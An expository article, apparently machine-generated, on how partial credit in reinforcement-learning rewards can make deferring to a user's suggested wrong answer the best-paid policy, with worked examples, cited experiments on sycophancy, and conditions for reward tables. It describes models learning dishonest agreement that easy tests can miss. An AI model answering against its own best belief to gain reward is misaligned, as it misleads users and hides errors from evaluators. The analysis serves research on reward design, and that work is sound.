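# Partial credit for plausible wrong answers in reinforcement learning, and what it teaches a model

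## What partial credit is and how rewards train a model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making the higher-scoring ones more likely. In this setting, partial credit means giving a wrong answer less reward than a correct answer but more than an ordinary mistake. Developers give it to answers that come close, meet some of the requirements or have the right form. It can also be given unintentionally. Human judges who like to see their own opinion repeated will score a wrong answer that agrees with them above one that doesn't, and a model that learns from their scores will get more reward by agreeing.

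Partial credit changes which answer gets the highest average reward, so it can change which answer a model learns to give. The theory for working out when this happens comes from the study of scoring rules, which began in the 1950s as a way to judge forecasters who state probabilities. Most experiments with language models date from 2025 and 2026.

### Policies, rewards and GRPO

A language model produces text by sampling, so it may give a different answer each time it runs on the same prompt. Researchers therefore treat the model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. On a multiple-choice question, a policy might produce option A in 50 runs out of 100, C in 30, and B and D in 10 each. Training shifts these probabilities by changing the model's weights.

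The simplest reward is 1 if the model's final answer matches a known correct one and 0 otherwise. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) describe this binary reward as the standard choice for training reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. It suits any task where a program can check the match, such as a mathematics problem with a numerical answer.

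Even a reward of this kind is a stand-in for what developers want. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that graders for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread an answer, and that tests for code never cover every input. The paper calls the score that drives training the "proxy reward" and the score that would express the developers' real aim the "ground truth reward". Partial credit is often a deliberate gap between the two, since the aim is a fully correct answer but the proxy also gives some reward to answers that fall short of that.

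Most of the experiments on partial credit use a training algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and computes an advantage for each one. The advantage is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO then adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

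Whether training makes an answer more or less likely therefore depends on the rewards of the other answers in its group. An answer with a reward of 0.5 becomes more likely if the group's average is 0.3 and less likely if it is 0.7. Some developers also add a KL penalty, weighted by β, to keep the policy close to the model it started from.

### Confidence, calibration and scoring rules

How often a policy gives an answer can differ from how likely that answer is to be right. A model can answer A in every run and still be right only six times in ten on questions of that kind. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) defines confidence as an estimate of how likely one specific answer is to be correct, and distinguishes it from uncertainty, which describes how widely the model's beliefs spread over all the answers. "The answer the model thinks most likely" is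 shorthand for the answer with the highest confidence. Researchers can estimate confidence by asking the model to state a number, reading the probability of the words in its answer, or training a second model to predict when the first is right, but these methods can give different results.

Confidence can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so a perfectly calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its numerical level. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and has 60% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are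 wrong. Conversely, a model with 99% confidence in every right answer and 90% in every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is badly overconfident.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues reviewed studies in which values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its less confident answers, this model would have to withhold 52% of its correct ones.

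Training on a binary reward can leave a model with stated confidence that neither matches its accuracy nor separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Damani and colleagues used this reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. The model answered 63.0% correctly, but the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.37. Its AUROC was 0.50, roughly what a model would score by claiming near-certainty every time. The binary reward doesn't discourage this, because a lucky guess earns 1 and a wrong guess earns no less than answering "I don't know".

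A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a score to a stated probability once the outcome is known. The best-known one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right:

- stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21;
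- stating 1 gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30;
- stating 0.5 gives 0.25.

Stating the true belief gives the best average score, whatever that belief is. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Many reasonable-looking rules lack it. If the score were the plain difference instead of the squared one, stating 0.7 would give an average penalty of 0.42 and stating 1 would give only 0.30, so the forecaster would do better to exaggerate. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit a general description of the proper rules to McCarthy in 1956. They also warn that some authors define scores so that higher is better, which matters when a scoring rule becomes part of a reward.

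Like a score for probabilities, a reward for answers can be tested by whether a model does best when it reports what it believes, which here means giving the answer it thinks is most likely to be right. A binary reward passes this test because an answer's expected reward is its chance of being right. When some wrong answers also earn credit, the most likely answer may no longer have the highest expected reward.

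### A question on which the user suggests an answer

For example, a model is asked a question with four options, A to D, and the user adds, "I think it is C". The correct option earns a reward of 1. If C is wrong, answering C still earns α, a number between 0 and 1. Any other wrong option earns 0.

A cue is anything in the prompt that points to a particular answer. Here the cue is the user's remark, which suggests C. Let q be the probability that C is right. The model's own answer is whichever of the other three it gives the highest probability, say A, and p is the probability that A is right. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because B or D might be correct. Both take account of everything in the prompt, including the remark, since users often know things. A specialist's remark may be a good reason to raise q.

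The honest answer is the one the model thinks most likely after taking the cue into account, so deference, which means giving the suggested answer, is not a fault in itself. If p is 0.3 and q is 0.5, the honest answer is C, and deference is honest. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.3, the honest answer is A, and a model that says C is giving an answer it thinks less likely.

Papers on sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with the user, define it in slightly different ways. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. By that definition, a model that defers honestly at q = 0.6 is sycophantic whenever the user turns out to be wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction or qualification. Comparing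 p with q can separate dishonesty from honest error because the comparison depends on the model's own estimates rather than on the correct answer.

### Where partial credit occurs

Several kinds of training give partial credit to answers that are not fully correct. Shang and colleagues trained a model to follow two instructions at once, where one might be to start the response with a verb. One version of their reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the response followed. Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*, trained models to grade how native a text sounds on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave 1 for matching the human annotators' grade and 0.5 for being one step away. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, asked a model for counterexamples to false mathematical statements. One of their rewards gave 1 for a valid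 counterexample and −0.20 for giving up. It gave between 0.10 and 0.35 for a well-formed proposal that failed to refute the statement, whether the proposal met none or all of the statement's conditions.

Rewards based on a rubric also give partial credit. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a version in which a judge checks a response against a list of weighted criteria, and the reward is the weighted total divided by the sum of the positive weights. A response that misses the most important criterion can still get most of the reward.

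A related case is a verdict that no checker can confirm. Tests can show that a program has a bug but not that it has none, so a reward based on tests will reward the verdict "correct" on any faulty program whose bug the tests miss. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied such rewards in *Honesty Is a Race*, and they see the same structure in the credit for rejected counterexamples and in rewards for saying "I don't know".

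A model can also earn credit for agreeing with the user when it is trained on human feedback. Developers collect comparisons in which people choose the better of two responses, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model supplies the score during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in a third. The preference was small and often strongest where the user was right, so only part of it rewards wrong answers.

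These cases differ from the running example, where the user's remark identifies in advance which answer will earn α if it is wrong. A grading model can't identify the grades one step from the right one, because it isn't given the right one. This difference affects the calculation.

### Why designers pay it

People usually give partial credit because an all-or-nothing reward can leave GRPO with no training signal. If every sampled answer in a group is wrong, every reward is 0, so the average and every advantage are also 0, and the prompt has no effect on the model. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* that this happens most on the hardest questions, the ones that could most extend what the model can do.

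The size of the problem depends on the model's success rate. If each of n samples succeeds independently with probability s, the whole group fails with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that, with groups of 16, about 18.5% of groups fail entirely when s is 0.1 and 2.8% when s is 0.2. For a question that the model solves once in a hundred attempts, the formula gives 85%.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) found that all the rewards were identical in 58.77% of the steps in an actual training run on mathematics problems, with groups of 8. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. However, these figures include groups in which every answer was right. Such groups become more common as the model improves, and they contain no wrong answers that could receive partial credit.

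Partial credit gives some wrong answers a higher reward than others. In *RLPF* (2026), a method for training models to write fast code, a failed attempt earns −0.05 if it contains no program, 0 if the program does not compile, 0.05 if it crashes and 0.10 if it runs but gives the wrong output. The model can therefore learn to produce programs that run even early in training, when nearly every attempt fails.

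Breaking the tie does not necessarily move the model toward the correct answer. Suppose A is correct in the running example and a group of eight samples contains three Cs and five Bs. The binary reward gives all eight zero, so the group does not change the model. With α at 0.5, the average reward is about 0.19. The Cs score above average and the Bs below, so the model becomes more likely to say C.

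The evidence that partial credit improves the final model is also weaker than the argument for it suggests. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the binary reward with one equal to the fraction of tests that a program passes. In the main experiment, the graded reward sped up early training, but the final models performed almost equally, solving 40.9% of problems on the first attempt with the graded reward and 40.6% with the binary reward. Given 16 attempts per problem, the model trained with the binary reward solved more, 57.6% against 55.6%. In *MENLO*, adding only the half point to the binary reward lowered the grader's accuracy at picking the better of two texts from 58.3% to 51.5%. The half point helped only when combined with a further bonus for ranking the two texts correctly, and accuracy was then 60.0%.

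Whatever its effect on performance, partial credit can change which answer earns the most reward on average. For the model with p = 0.5 and q = 0.3, the honest answer is A, which earns 0.5 on average. Answering C earns 1 with probability 0.3 and α otherwise, which averages 0.37 if α is 0.1 and 0.65 if α is 0.5. The honest answer earns more only while α is below (p − q)/(1 − q), here about 0.29. Any reward that gives credit for wrong answers raises the same question of whether the answer with the highest expected reward is still the one the model believes.

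## When repeating a suggested wrong answer pays best

The comparison between answering A and answering C extends to any values of p, q and α. The model's own answer earns p on average, and the suggested answer earns

q + α(1 − q), which equals α + (1 − α)q.

The remaining options never earn more than the model's own answer in expectation, since they are no more likely to be right and also earn 0 when wrong. Repeating the suggested answer therefore earns the highest expected reward whenever p is below α + (1 − α)q. A threshold rule that gives the model's own answer above this cutoff and the suggested answer below it maximizes expected reward on every question.

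### Special cases of the cutoff

When α = 0, the cutoff is q. Deferring to the user then earns more expected reward only when the suggested answer is more likely to be right than the model's own, which is exactly when deferring is honest. When α = 1, the cutoff is 1, and a model can get the full reward on every question by repeating what the user said.

If the model assigns zero probability to the cue being right, q is 0 and the cutoff is α. Repeating the cue then gives a certain reward of α, while the model's own answer gives a reward of 1 with probability p. At α = 0.5, the model's own answer has the higher expected reward only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

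On a question with only two options, the probabilities of the two answers sum to 1, so q = 1 − p. Substituting this into the condition gives p < α + (1 − α)(1 − p). The right-hand side simplifies to 1 − p + αp, so deferring earns more reward when p(2 − α) < 1, or p < 1/(2 − α). At α = 0.5 the cutoff is 2/3. A model that is 65% sure the user is wrong about a true-or-false question would earn 0.65 on average by saying so and 0.675 by agreeing.

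| α | Cutoff if the cue is known to be wrong | Cutoff if q = 0.2 | Cutoff with two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

### Deference from evidence and deference from credit

When p is below q, repeating the suggested answer is honest and would earn more reward on average even without partial credit. When p is between q and q + α(1 − q), repeating it is dishonest and earns more on average only because of the partial credit.

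This band is α(1 − q) wide, which is above zero for any positive α unless the suggested answer is certain to be right. It is widest for the suggestions least likely to be right. At α = 0.5, its width is 0.5 when the suggestion is certainly wrong and 0.3 when the suggestion has a 40% chance of being right.

Telling the two kinds of deference apart requires knowing how far the user's remark should have moved the model. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for questions with four options. Suppose a source names the right option with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong ones at random. By Bayes' rule, its suggestion should add log(3r/(1 − r)) to the log-odds of the suggested answer, which multiplies the odds by 3r/(1 − r). The other options keep their proportions to one another. The shift in log-odds is zero for a source that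 is right 25% of the time, which is no better than chance, and negative for a less accurate source.

Take a model that, before it reads the user's remark, gives A a probability of 0.5, C 0.2, and B and D 0.15 each. The user suggests C, and α is 0.5. The outcome depends on how often such users are right:

| How often the user is right | q | p | Expected reward for C | Honest answer | Best-paid answer |
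|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.54 | A | A |
| 25% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | A | C |
| 40% | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.67 | A | C |
| 70% | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.82 | C | C |

C becomes the honest answer once users are right more than about 45% of the time, but it brings the highest reward once they are right more than about 14% of the time. Between those rates, the model would get more reward by answering C even though it thinks another answer is more likely. A user who is wrong unusually often is less of a problem here, because their suggestion helps to rule out C and so raises p.

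The two influences can add up in a trained model. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues built a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) and taught it 800 artificial questions along with hints from two sources. One source carried no information, and the other justified a shift of 1 in log-odds. They then trained the model with a KL penalty and a reward of 1 for choosing the hinted answer, whether or not it was right. The model learned to follow the uninformative source substantially, and it followed the informative one more, even though the reward was the same for both. Counting how often this model agreed with a hint therefore wouldn't show how much of the agreement came from evidence.

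### How much credit it takes

Any positive α creates the band, but the credit induces deference only on questions that fall inside it. If a question has K options and the model knows that the suggested one is wrong, the other K − 1 options share all the probability, so the most likely of them has a probability of at least 1/(K − 1). If α is below 1/(K − 1), p can never fall below the cutoff and the credit never induces deference. The limit is 1/3 with four options and 1/9 with ten. With two options it is 1, because a model that knows one answer is wrong also knows the other is right.

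This protection weakens quickly if the suggestion might be right. The model's own answer is then right with probability at least (1 − q)/(K − 1), and the smallest α that can induce dishonest deference falls to 1/(K − 1) − q/(1 − q). With four options, this is about 0.22 when q is 0.1 and 0.08 when q is 0.2. It reaches zero at q = 0.25, where the suggestion is as likely to be right as a random guess. For q between 0.25 and 0.5, even a tiny credit can make the model repeat the suggestion when p is just above q.

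When a question has no fixed list of options, a guess has no guaranteed minimum chance of being right. The model's best guess at an obscure date may have a 5% chance of being right. Repeating the user's date for a credit of 0.1 would then earn more on average than that guess, even if the model could identify the user's date as wrong.

### A worked example with easy and hard questions

Suppose the cue in every prompt is wrong and the model has learned this. On half the questions its own answer has a 0.9 chance of being right, and on the other half 0.4. With α at 0.5, the cutoff is also 0.5, so a model following the threshold rule gives its own answer on the easy half and repeats the suggested answer on the hard half.

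| Policy | Average reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the honest answer | 0.65 | 65% |
| Threshold rule | 0.70 | 45% |
| Always give the suggested answer | 0.50 | 0% |

Moving from honest answers to the threshold rule raises the reward by 0.05 and lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points. A developer who tracked only the reward during training would see a modest improvement.

A smaller credit doesn't necessarily do less harm. At α = 0.41, the threshold rule earns 0.655, barely more than the honest policy, but its accuracy is still 45%. At α = 0.39, the honest policy earns more and accuracy returns to 65%. The change is this sharp because all the hard questions have the same p. With a realistic spread of difficulty, accuracy would fall more gradually as α rose and the model deferred on more questions. Deferring on a question gains α − p in expected reward and loses p in expected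 accuracy, so questions with p just below α would still lose the most accuracy for the least reward.

### Chow's rule

The same calculation is used in pattern recognition, where a system sorts inputs into classes and can hand difficult cases to a person. In 1970 Chow worked out when such a system should reject a case, meaning decline to classify it. If the penalty is 1 for an error, c for a rejection and 0 for a correct classification, the system should reject a case when the probability of its most likely class is below 1 − c. In *kNN Confidence and Rejection*, Dalitz states the rule for many classes, which is to reject a case when every class has a probability below 1 − t, where t is a chosen threshold.

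Subtracting each cost from 1 turns it into a reward. A correct classification then earns 1, an error earns 0 and a rejection earns a guaranteed 1 − c. A model that knows the user's suggestion is wrong faces the same choice, with α in place of 1 − c. A rejection cost of 0.2 corresponds to a credit of 0.8.

Scoring schemes that allow "I don't know" follow the same pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t), so a target of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. Answering has a positive expected score only when p, the probability of being correct, is above t. Adding t/(1 − t) to all three scores and then multiplying them by 1 − t leaves the best choice unchanged, and the scores become 1 for a correct answer,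 t for "I don't know" and 0 for a mistake. The penalty for mistakes is therefore equivalent to partial credit of t for "I don't know".

The consequences differ because users can see when a model abstains. In the example with easy and hard questions, a model that received the sure 0.5 for abstaining would answer 45% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, and abstain on the other 50%, which its user could look up elsewhere. When the sure 0.5 comes from repeating the suggestion, the same model answers 45% correctly and 55% incorrectly, and the user can't tell which answers are wrong. Bottman and Oblomkov call the comparison in their own experiments Chow's rule "with the roles reversed", because the model gets a certain reward for making an unsupported claim and takes a gamble by making an honest attempt.

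A suggested answer also differs from an abstention because it may be right. Chow's cutoff depends only on the penalties, so it is the same for every case, but the cutoff for deference rises with q. A model therefore has to judge the suggestion as well as its own answer.

### Why an easy test can miss it

A model that follows the threshold rule behaves honestly whenever its confidence is above the cutoff. On a test with only the easy questions from the example, it would score 90%, the same as an honest model, even if every prompt suggested a wrong answer. If a tenth of the questions were hard, it would score 81% and the honest model 85%, a gap that is easy to attribute to chance on a small test. A test without suggestions would not reveal the deference. Checking the cases where the model contradicts the user would be misleading, because the deferential model would look more accurate than the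 honest one. It contradicts the user only on easy questions and is right 90% of those times, while the honest model contradicts the user on every question and is right 65% of the time.

Existing models yield more to a suggested wrong answer when they are unsure. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked a model each question many times and counted it as certain if it always gave the same answer. They then suggested a randomly chosen wrong answer and gave the model the chance to switch. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched in 7.0% of the cases where it had been certain and 77.2% of the cases where it had not. Its overall rate was only 9.9% because it had usually been certain. For GPT-5.4 the two rates were 5.5% and 21.9%. Olmo 3.1 32B, however, switched on about 5% of business questions whether it had been certain or not. *Claim Framing as a Driver of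 LLM Sycophancy* (2026) similarly reports that user opinions influence models most on difficult questions and least on the easiest.

These results fit the threshold rule, but they don't establish that partial credit caused the switching. An uncertain model has good reason to take a user's suggestion into account, so some of the switching may have been honest. The results also show how much an average over mostly easy questions can understate switching on the hard ones.

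### The share of correct cues in training

A model also learns in training how often suggestions are right. Suppose it would get a four-option question right 90% of the time without a cue, and the other three options are equally likely to be right. By the formula for a source's reliability, deferring is honest once more than 90% of suggestions are right. With α at 0.5, deferring has the higher expected reward once more than 81% are right. On a question the model would get right 60% of the time, these thresholds are 60% and 29%. If 85% of the suggestions in training were right, a model trained without partial credit would give its own answer on the first question and defer on the second. A model trained with the credit would maximize its expected reward by deferring on both.

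When every suggestion in training is right, α has no effect because the model never receives it. Repeating the suggestion always earns 1, while solving the problem independently earns 1 only when the model succeeds. The data contain no case in which agreeing is a mistake, so a model can learn to agree without learning when it shouldn't.

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, found this effect with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses and receives no reward. They trained the small model Gemma 2B on problems about greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed a solution, which was always correct, and the response confirmed it. After training, the model more often confirmed wrong solutions to problems it could solve when asked directly. The habit spread to other mathematics and, to a lesser degree, to capital cities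 and medical advice. Adding examples that corrected users about capital cities did not remove the habit on divisor problems. Only examples that corrected wrong divisor solutions removed it there. The results varied widely between runs.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, obtained the same side effect with nearly the same data, and reduced it by adding to the training prompts a sentence that told the model the user's solution was correct. This may have worked because the sentence already explains the agreement in the examples, so training puts less pressure on the model to become agreeable in general. However, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

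Training that mostly teaches a model to resist users can also teach it to reject good advice. For example, if every suggestion in training is wrong and α is 0, the best policy is never to give the suggested answer. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested how models respond to valid corrections, using 1,000 questions that they had first answered wrongly. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of the corrections.

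The natural remedy is to include both right and wrong suggestions, so that neither agreeing nor disagreeing always succeeds. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes training data that paired prompts containing a wrong opinion with prompts containing a right one, to keep the model from learning to always disagree. A balanced mixture may not be enough. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that methods for reducing unsupported agreement often also reduced justified changes of mind, even when the training also aimed to preserve them. It found that the two behaviours depend on overlapping parts of the network, though the amount of overlap varied between models and tasks.

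### What the calculation assumes

The cutoff is calculated for a fixed p, but training can improve the model's own answers. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded a model for logical refutations that a program could check, the valid share of its refutations rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. Honest attempts that earn slightly less than the unsupported claim at the start of training could therefore earn more by the end, but only if the model keeps making them long enough to improve.

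The model also needs a signal that distinguishes its likely successes from its likely failures. Chow assumed that the probabilities were known exactly, but *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the cutoff a probability falls. With a rejection cost of 0.2, the decision is the same whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8. Good discrimination can therefore be enough even when calibration is poor, provided that training finds the right place to divide the two groups.

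If the model in the worked example couldn't tell easy questions from hard ones, it would do best to be honest. Its own answers would score 0.65 on average and the suggested answers 0.50, so it would always give its own. Dishonesty that raises the reward therefore depends on the model knowing where it is weak. A model with wrong estimates of p and q can also defer to the suggested answer in good faith where a better-informed model would not.

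Finally, the calculation identifies the policy with the highest expected reward, but training may stop well short of it. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with rewards that made abstaining the better choice when its confidence was below a stated threshold. Their changes to the reinforcement learning produced no consistent gains over 252 updates per run. A separate component, trained to predict which of the original model's answers were right, did better. On one set of trivia questions, it raised the share the system answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. The questions and the model's answers thus contained enough information for better decisions about when to answer, but training on the reward alone did not reliably produce them.

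## Which reward tables keep the most likely answer best

Credit for a suggested answer is only one way to reward mistakes, and some other ways leave the honest answer with the highest expected reward. A table can describe them all. It has a row for each answer the model could give and a column for each answer that could be correct. The entry R(a, t) is the reward for giving answer a when t is correct. With α at 0.5, the question on which the user suggests C has this table:

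| Answer given | A is correct | B is correct | C is correct | D is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Researchers in classification use the same kind of table with costs in place of rewards. The rule, given in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), is to predict the class with the lowest expected cost. For rewards, this means multiplying each entry in a row by the probability of its column, adding the results and choosing the row with the highest total.

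### The condition and its proof

A table keeps the most likely answer best if, whatever the model believes, the answer it thinks most likely also has the highest expected reward. With three or more options, this is true exactly when

- a correct answer earns f(t) + k, and
- every wrong answer earns f(t),

where k is positive and the same in every column. The amount f(t) can be any number and can differ between columns.

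Under such a table, an answer's expected reward is k times its probability, plus the average of f(t), weighted by the probability the model assigns to each t. That average is the same whichever answer the model gives, so the most likely answer has the highest expected reward.

To see that no other table works, take any two answers, a and b, and let D(t) be R(a, t) − R(b, t), the amount by which a out-earns b when t is correct. If a and b tie as the most likely answers, their expected rewards must be equal, because the slightest shift in belief toward either one has to make that one the best. This has three consequences:

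1. If the model gives a and b a probability of 0.5 each, equal rewards require D(a) + D(b) = 0.
2. If it gives them 0.4 each and a third option, c, the remaining 0.2, equal rewards require 0.4(D(a) + D(b)) + 0.2D(c) = 0. The first term is zero, so D(c) is also zero, and a and b earn the same when c is correct. This holds for any three options, so all the wrong answers in a column earn the same amount, f(t).
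3. D(a) is therefore the margin of a correct answer over a wrong one in column a, and D(b) is minus the corresponding margin in column b. Since they sum to zero, the two margins are equal. Their common value, k, is positive because a model that is certain of a must earn more by giving it.

With two options, each column contains only one wrong answer, so the second step isn't needed. The margins must still be equal.

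Gneiting (2017), in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?*, proves that choosing the most probable category minimizes expected loss only if every error has the same loss, apart from a constant added to each column of the loss table and the choice of unit. Gneiting also quotes the statistician David Hand, who says such a loss "is rarely what users of classification methods really want". A developer who wants the most likely answer has to treat all errors on a question as equally bad, even if some are worse than others.

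### Which kinds of credit pass

| Reward for a wrong answer (a correct one earns 1) | Same for all wrong answers in a column? | Same margin in every column? | Most likely answer always best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for any wrong answer | Yes | Yes, 0.8 | Yes |
| −1 for any wrong answer | Yes | Yes, 2 | Yes |
| α for the suggested answer only | No | No | No |
| α for any wrong answer, if the suggestion is wrong | Yes | No, 1 − α or 1 | No |
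| 0.5 for an answer one step from the correct one | No | No | No |

A flat consolation credit or a flat penalty keeps the most likely answer best because it is the same for every wrong answer to a question. Its size can vary from question to question, since the model chooses between answers to one question at a time. A flat penalty makes answering less attractive relative to abstaining, but it doesn't change which answer is best.

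Giving α to every wrong answer whenever the user's suggestion is wrong stops C from earning more than the other wrong answers, but it can still favor C over a more likely answer. A correct answer still earns 1 in every column, so its margin over a wrong answer is smaller where the suggestion is wrong. For the model with p = 0.5 and q = 0.3, and α at 0.5, answering A earns 0.60 on average and answering C earns 0.65. The developer could restore the condition by also raising the reward for a correct answer to 1 + α whenever the suggestion is wrong.

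Tables that meet the condition don't help developers who use partial credit to get a training signal from hard questions. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so f(t) adds the same amount to every reward in a group and disappears when GRPO subtracts the average. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes k. Every table that meets the condition therefore trains the model just as the binary reward does, and gives no signal when every answer in a group is wrong. To get a signal from such a group, the reward has to distinguish between wrong answers, and for some beliefs the model could hold about the correct answer, this gives a less likely answer a higher expected reward than the most likely one.

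Outputs that contain no answer are an exception. Giving 0.1 to a wrong answer in the right format and 0 to an unreadable output does not change the ranking of the answers. The unreadable output never earns more than an answer, so training does not favor it.

Small differences in reward between wrong answers also do limited harm. If a correct answer earns 1 and wrong answers earn between 0 and ε, a less likely answer can earn more on average than the most likely one only if their probabilities of being correct differ by less than ε. In the *RLPF* rewards for code, a program that runs but gives the wrong output earns 0.05 more than one that crashes. Suppose a correct program earned 1, and a model could write either a simple program that was certain to run but give the wrong output, or an ambitious one that would crash if it was wrong. The simple program would earn more on average only if the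 ambitious one had less than about a 5% chance of being right. On very hard problems, many attempts might fall below that.

### The belief triangle

For three options, a triangle with corners A, B and C can show the effect of a reward. Each point in the triangle represents a belief about which option is correct. Corner A represents certainty that A is correct, a point on the side between A and B gives C a probability of zero, and the centre gives each option a probability of one third. *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (Borgwardt and Frongillo, 2017) draws this triangle for a forecaster who must say whether tomorrow will bring sun, rain or snow.

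With a binary reward, straight lines from the centre of the triangle to the midpoints of its sides divide it into three equal regions, one around each corner. In each region, the answer at that corner has the highest expected reward.

Credit for C moves the borders of C's region toward A and B. The border between A and B stays on the line where the two are equally likely, but it gets shorter as the point where all three regions meet moves away from C.

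| α | Belief at which the regions meet (A, B, C) | C's share of the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 67% |
| 0.75 | They no longer meet | 90% |

At α = 0.5, the meeting point reaches the side opposite C. Above 0.5, the regions for A and B are separate triangles in their own corners, with C's region between them. A model that gives C zero probability and splits the rest evenly between A and B then earns the highest expected reward by answering C.

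The shares describe the triangle, not the questions a model will be given. If the model is nearly certain on most questions, most of its beliefs are near the corners, where partial credit has little effect.

### What a table can ask for

A reward can draw out more from a model than its most likely answer. In *Eliciting Truthful Answers to Multiple-Choice Questions*, Lambert and Shoham (2009) studied the general case, in which a respondent chooses one of several listed answers about an uncertain event and the payment depends on the choice and the outcome. The listed answers need not be the possible outcomes. They could be "rain is more likely than not" and "rain is unlikely". Lambert and Shoham worked out when payments can make the truthful choice the best one.

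*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) generalizes this result by showing that a suitable payment exists exactly when the regions of beliefs where each answer is truthful form a power diagram. A power diagram gives each answer a point, called its site, and a number, called its weight. Each belief then belongs to the answer for which the squared distance from the belief to the site, minus the weight, is smallest.

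This is because an answer's expected reward is linear in the model's probabilities. The squared distance between a belief x and a site s is |x|² − 2s·x + |s|², where s·x is the sum of the products of their coordinates. The term |x|² is the same for every site, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and the rest is linear in x. Finding the site with the smallest weighted distance is therefore the same calculation as finding the answer with the highest expected reward.

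For the most likely answer, the sites can be the corners of the triangle, with equal weights. Frongillo and Kash also show that if no more regions of a diagram meet at a point than necessary, the sites can be changed without changing the diagram only by shifting them all together or scaling them all by the same factor. The diagram for the most likely answer is of this kind. The shift corresponds to f(t) and the scaling to k, so the condition on reward tables is a special case of their theorem.

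For some simple questions, no reward table makes the truthful answer always the best one. Suppose a developer asks a model whether any of three options has more than a 50% chance of being right, and sets rewards for "yes" and "no" that depend only on which option is correct. A model that is certain of A should say "yes", so "yes" must earn more than "no" when A is correct. The same is true for B and C. "Yes" therefore earns more whichever option is correct, so a model that thinks all three are equally likely would also say "yes", even though its truthful answer is "no". To learn how confident the model is, the developer has to ask for more than "yes" or "no", such as which option the model has in mind.

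### Credit for closeness

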